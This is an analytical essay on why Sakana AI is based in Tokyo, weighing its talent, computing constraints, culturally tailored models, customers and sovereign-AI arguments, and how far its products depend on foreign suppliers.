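The founding team of nine is only weak evidence that Tokyo could draw people from abroad. Ha and Jones already lived there, and Ito is Japanese. Four of the other six had worked or studied at Japanese institutions: Takuya Akiba at Preferred Networks, Makoto Shing at Rinna, Tarin Clanuwat at the National Institute of Informatics and Qi Sun at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. Yujin Tang came from Google Brain, which had a team in Tokyo, so he may have been there already. Robert Lange, whose background was at Google DeepMind and TU Berlin, is the most likely to have moved for the job. Crichton (2024), in *Why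 Tokyo’s Sakana AI is pioneering a new vanguard of national AI*, also said the company had drawn early employees from ambitious AI labs in Japan.

At first, Tokyo mainly had enough good researchers for a small lab, and other employers had brought some of them there. Sakana AI grew from ten people in April 2024 to more than 100, including contractors, in September 2025. It says top researchers have come to Japan from around the world to join it, but does not say how many.

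Ito told JST that researchers needed both a pleasant city and an interesting company to join. He hoped Jones's presence would attract "the second and third Llion Joneses". Jones himself came to Japan because he had enjoyed a holiday there and Google had an office in the country.

### Scarce computing power

Ha has long believed that constraints produce intelligence, but he did not at first give this as a reason to be in Japan. On the Lux Capital podcast, he talked about limiting his researchers' computing power when Crichton asked about company culture, not when Crichton asked about Tokyo. He had just raised $30 million, so the limit was his own choice.

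By September 2025 he was using the lab's location to explain its method. In AFP's *Top Japan start-up Sakana AI touts nature-inspired tech* (2025), he said that a new company trying to build a gigantic model had little chance of success, "especially in Japan", where the resources to run large data centres are scarce.

In the summer of 2026 the company reversed this explanation and presented its method as the reason for its location. Announcing its RSI Lab, which works on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves how AI itself is developed, Sakana AI said it had put the lab in Tokyo because building AI in Japan was "the ultimate design constraint". The company had already been in Tokyo for three years, and the lab was unlikely to go anywhere else. Scarcity looks like a later justification for choosing Japan, though it is probably a sincere description of how Ha likes to work.

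A shortage of computing power is also a weak argument for Japan in particular, because a company can ration computing power anywhere. Sakana AI has also been glad to get more of it. In early 2024 the Japanese government chose it as one of seven institutions to receive supercomputer time under GENIAC, a programme to strengthen generative AI in Japan. The grant gave the company several months on a cluster of the latest graphics chips (GPUs). In *We received a supercomputing grant from the Japanese government*, the company described itself as still rather "GPU Poor" and looked forward to scaling up its ideas. Such support for a start-up of about ten people is arguably a better reason to be in Japan than a shortage of computers, but the founders had already chosen Japan when the grant came.

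Akiba gave a more careful account of computing power at the October 2026 symposium, which Sakana AI wrote up. He agreed that AI developers are competing to use more GPUs, but said they use most of them for experiments. He cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development. In his view,

progress = computing power × research efficiency

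where efficiency is how much a team learns from each experiment. If he is right, a lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power must be ten times as efficient just to keep up. Scarcity helps only if it raises efficiency by more than it cuts computing power. Akiba did not say that it does. He credited efficiency to having very good researchers and using AI heavily in their work.

The best evidence for Ha's view may be ALE-Agent, a program that won a programming contest with 804 human participants. According to Sakana AI, it used $1,300 of computing. But Akiba described ALE-Agent as part of the company's work on getting more out of powerful existing models. The $1,300 does not include the cost of training those models, so this way of saving money depends on someone else spending heavily to train them.

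### Models for other cultures

The founders made the cultural argument from the start. In August 2023 they told the Financial Times that training models to work well in non-Western societies would be "a catalyst in the next technological breakthrough", Silicon UK reported.

So far there is little sign of such a breakthrough. Maths in Japanese was a good first problem for Sakana AI's evolutionary model merging, but the method is not specific to Japanese and might have worked as well for maths in another language. The company has also made models with Japanese content, including a chatbot trained on about 25 million characters of text from books of the Edo period (1603–1868).

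A more modest argument is that foreign models serve Japan badly and leave a gap for a local company. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government has described Sakana AI as filling this gap, saying that few AI tools know local cultures well. But the best American models now know a great deal about Japan, as one of Sakana AI's own tests showed. That test, JFinBench, was published in November 2026 and uses that year's questions from six Japanese financial qualifying exams, including those for public accountants and tax accountants.

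| Model | Score without tools | Score with web access and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.6 | 97.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best model with downloadable weights) | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1 | 74.7 |

Kimi K2.6 matters here because Sakana AI built Namazu, its language model for Japan, on it. The published results do not include Namazu, which may well do better than its base. Missing knowledge was the most common cause of wrong answers for most of the models. Among nine models with downloadable weights, the larger ones generally scored higher (the correlation was 0.82), which is awkward for Sakana AI because it had hoped to get by with small models.

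A model that answers questions about Japanese tax law correctly may still not suit Japanese users. Akiba said that Sakana AI had trained Namazu to show less geopolitical bias, understand Japanese culture better and communicate in a way that Japanese users find comfortable. The cultural argument is probably stronger for manners and values than for knowledge.

### Customers

By April 2024 Sakana AI was benefiting from a surge of interest from Japanese companies wanting to catch up in AI, according to The Japan Times (2024). It was exploring projects with NTT and Sony, and hoped for work from government agencies and defence contractors. In January, Lux Capital co-founder Josh Wolfe had mentioned Japan's "giant enterprise software market". But Ha had no plan to make money in the first year, so demand better explains why the company stayed in Japan than why it started there.

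Foreign companies can sell to the same customers, and Japan is not an easy market. In the AFP interview that The Standard published, Ha said there were "a lot of business challenges" and that working environments were very different from those in Europe, China or the United States. But he thought building the company in Japan from the ground up was an advantage. The partnerships with MUFG and Daiwa suggest he was right, at least about large financial companies.

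Ito wanted the government to be a customer too. He told JST that governments do more for AI by using it themselves than by giving subsidies, holding events or changing taxes. He gave the example of the Netherlands, which he said used AI to screen visa applications. He thought seeing AI at work in government would reassure people and teach them about it.

This advice suited a company that wanted public contracts and had already accepted a subsidy of computing time. It may still be right, because a customer brings a real problem and expects a working answer, whereas a grant pays for experiments. But visa screening is a risky first use. Applicants whom a system wrongly flags are mostly abroad, cannot vote in the country that refused them and may never learn what went wrong, so a government could use a bad system for years without hearing much about it. To reassure people, the government would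 have to look for the errors and publish them.

### Sovereign AI

Sakana AI's American investors emphasized *sovereign AI*, meaning AI that a country can build, run or control without depending on foreign suppliers. In Sakana AI's January 2024 announcement, Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures predicted that most countries would want their own models for national security and to suit their languages, cultures and values. Wolfe argued that Asia needed a leading AI company and that Japan, a democracy and an American ally, was the place for it.

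Crichton gave the longest version of the argument. He thought AI was too important for any one company or country to monopolise for long, and expected several national centres, like DeepMind in Britain and Mistral in France. He also said that Japan's economy was recovering and that international investors were losing interest in China. Those last two points explain why an American fund wanted to invest in Japan in 2024, but have little to do with why Ha and Jones worked there.

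American funds paying for Japan's independence in AI is somewhat odd, but Ito's view makes it less of a problem. He told JST that people often called for "homegrown AI" for reasons such as security, but that the ability to develop AI mattered most. He wanted world-class companies to do business in Japan and good researchers to follow. A lab with foreign money and staff can contribute to that, as long as its people work in Japan.

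Ha has put more weight on the danger of depending on others. At a news conference in May 2025, he warned that AI services could become "a bargaining chip for countries" as American policy turned inward, and said that Japan should be able to produce its own AI for defence and cybersecurity (The Japan Times, 2025). That September, he told AFP that a provider might turn off its models.

Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the American government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable. The block changed how the Japanese government defined sovereign AI, a shift that Hiroki Habuka, a policy fellow at Japan's Cabinet Office, discussed in CSIS's *Japan's Take on AI Sovereignty with Hiroki Habuka*. The block evidently did not last, since Sakana AI tested Fable 5 for JFinBench and published its cost per question in November. But even a few weeks would be a long time for a bank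 or ministry that relied on Fable to go without it.

The company has since moved closer to the language that Ito played down. When it announced its defence subsidiary in November 2026, with Ito at its head, Sakana AI wrote that strengthening national security with "homegrown AI cannot wait". Ito may not have written that line, and secret military work is a special case. The company also does not seem to want independence from the United States in general. Earlier that month it appointed two Americans, former National Security Agency director Michael Rogers and former CIA station chief Tom Moran, as advisers on defence and cybersecurity.

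### How independent the products are

At the October 2026 symposium, Ha said that Japan's AI sovereignty rested on pre-training, post-training (adapting a model after pre-training) and orchestration. Sakana AI already sold products based on post-training and orchestration, and was about to begin pre-training. All three depend on foreign suppliers to some extent.

| Model | Sakana AI's part | Foreign part | If foreign supply stopped |
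|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | The model that assigns the work | Other companies' models that help do it | Fugu would lose the models concerned |
| Namazu | Training for Japanese language and business | Kimi K2.6, from China's Moonshot AI | The current version would still run |
| Namazu Small | Further pre-training and all post-training | Base model from America's NVIDIA | The current version would still run |
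| Sawara Small (planned) | The whole model | Probably the chips | The model would still run on existing chips |

Fugu is itself a language model. It answers some requests directly and delegates others to other models, then checks and combines their results. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* argues that this protects customers because Fugu can replace any model it loses access to. It also reports that the stronger version, Fugu Ultra, matched Fable 5 on demanding tests without using it. If so, a customer cut off from Fable in June could have switched to Fugu without losing much.

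This works well when one supplier disappears, but less well if several disappear together. Suppose Fugu relied on three suppliers, each with a one in ten chance of cutting off Japan in a given year. If the cut-offs were independent, the chance of losing all three would be one in a thousand. But if all three were American and a single export rule covered them, the chance would be one in ten, the same as with one supplier.

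Adding models with downloadable weights would reduce this risk, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a company runs on its own computers. Sakana AI planned to add such models, as well as its own. It has also trained Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to assign the work, and reported that this version performed as well as the original. The aim was to meet the different sovereignty requirements of Japanese customers.

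Namazu already has this protection. Sakana AI took Kimi K2.6, trained it further on its own data, and tried to make it less likely to avoid certain topics or give slanted answers. Moonshot cannot take back the published weights, but it could stop publishing new ones, and Namazu would gradually fall behind. Sakana AI also had no control over Kimi's original training data.

Sakana AI went a step further with Namazu Small, which it announced in late November 2026. The company started from a base model that NVIDIA had pre-trained, continued the pre-training and did all the post-training itself. Namazu Small has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), few enough for a customer to run it on its own machines and keep it entirely in Japan. On average over 25 tests it beat an NVIDIA model about four times its size, and it was especially good at research with web search. But it scored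 only 8.0 on a test of factual questions in Japanese, compared with 9.2 for NVIDIA's own model of the same size and 24.9 for the larger one, so a customer would be wise to let it look facts up.

The company intends to control all the training data and methods for Sawara, a provisional name, from the beginning. Akiba said pre-training of the small model would start in December 2026 and a larger one would follow. He also said the AI his team already used in its research was probably not the company's own, so even Sawara will have some foreign help. He hoped Sawara would take over some of that research work and help develop its successors.

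None of the products on sale in 2026 is sovereign AI if the term means using no foreign suppliers. They come closer to meeting Ito's standard, because each gives people in Japan practice at a different part of building AI. If Sawara works, it should fill the largest gap.

### A company in Japan or for Japan

Ito told JST in 2025 that he wanted Sakana AI to have some of the best technology in the world and to be a company that "just happens to be in Japan". In 2026 Ha told Romero that Sakana AI was "founded in Japan to develop AI technology for Japan". Moving abroad would change little about the company Ito described but would defeat the purpose Ha gave for it.

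Ito and Ha were talking about different things, however. Ito was explaining how to attract researchers, and he thought the company should not work only on Japanese problems because researchers would want ones that mattered outside Japan. Ha had just said that the three founders had different motives, and he was explaining his own. He was also contrasting himself with Japanese founders who wanted to go international at once. At first, Sakana AI did roughly what both men described, hiring people to work on universal problems and selling the results mainly in Japan.

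Ha's version probably makes the founding sound more deliberate than it was, since he had earlier said that Tokyo was simply home. But he and Jones were already talking about models for non-Western societies in 2023, so he did not invent that purpose afterwards.

The two aims compete for people and money. Researchers who are teaching a model Japanese business manners can't spend that time looking for a replacement for the transformer. Ha told AFP that he wanted to keep the research team small and "niche" while the part of the company that served Japanese customers grew, and that balancing the two was a challenge.

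By late 2026 the company was pursuing both aims harder. On 27 November it set up Sakana Defense, which has to keep secrets for the Japanese state, so its location in Japan cannot be incidental. Ito runs it, though he had wanted a company that just happened to be in Japan. On 2 December Sakana AI released its chatbot as a mobile app in Japan and seven other markets, including the United States.
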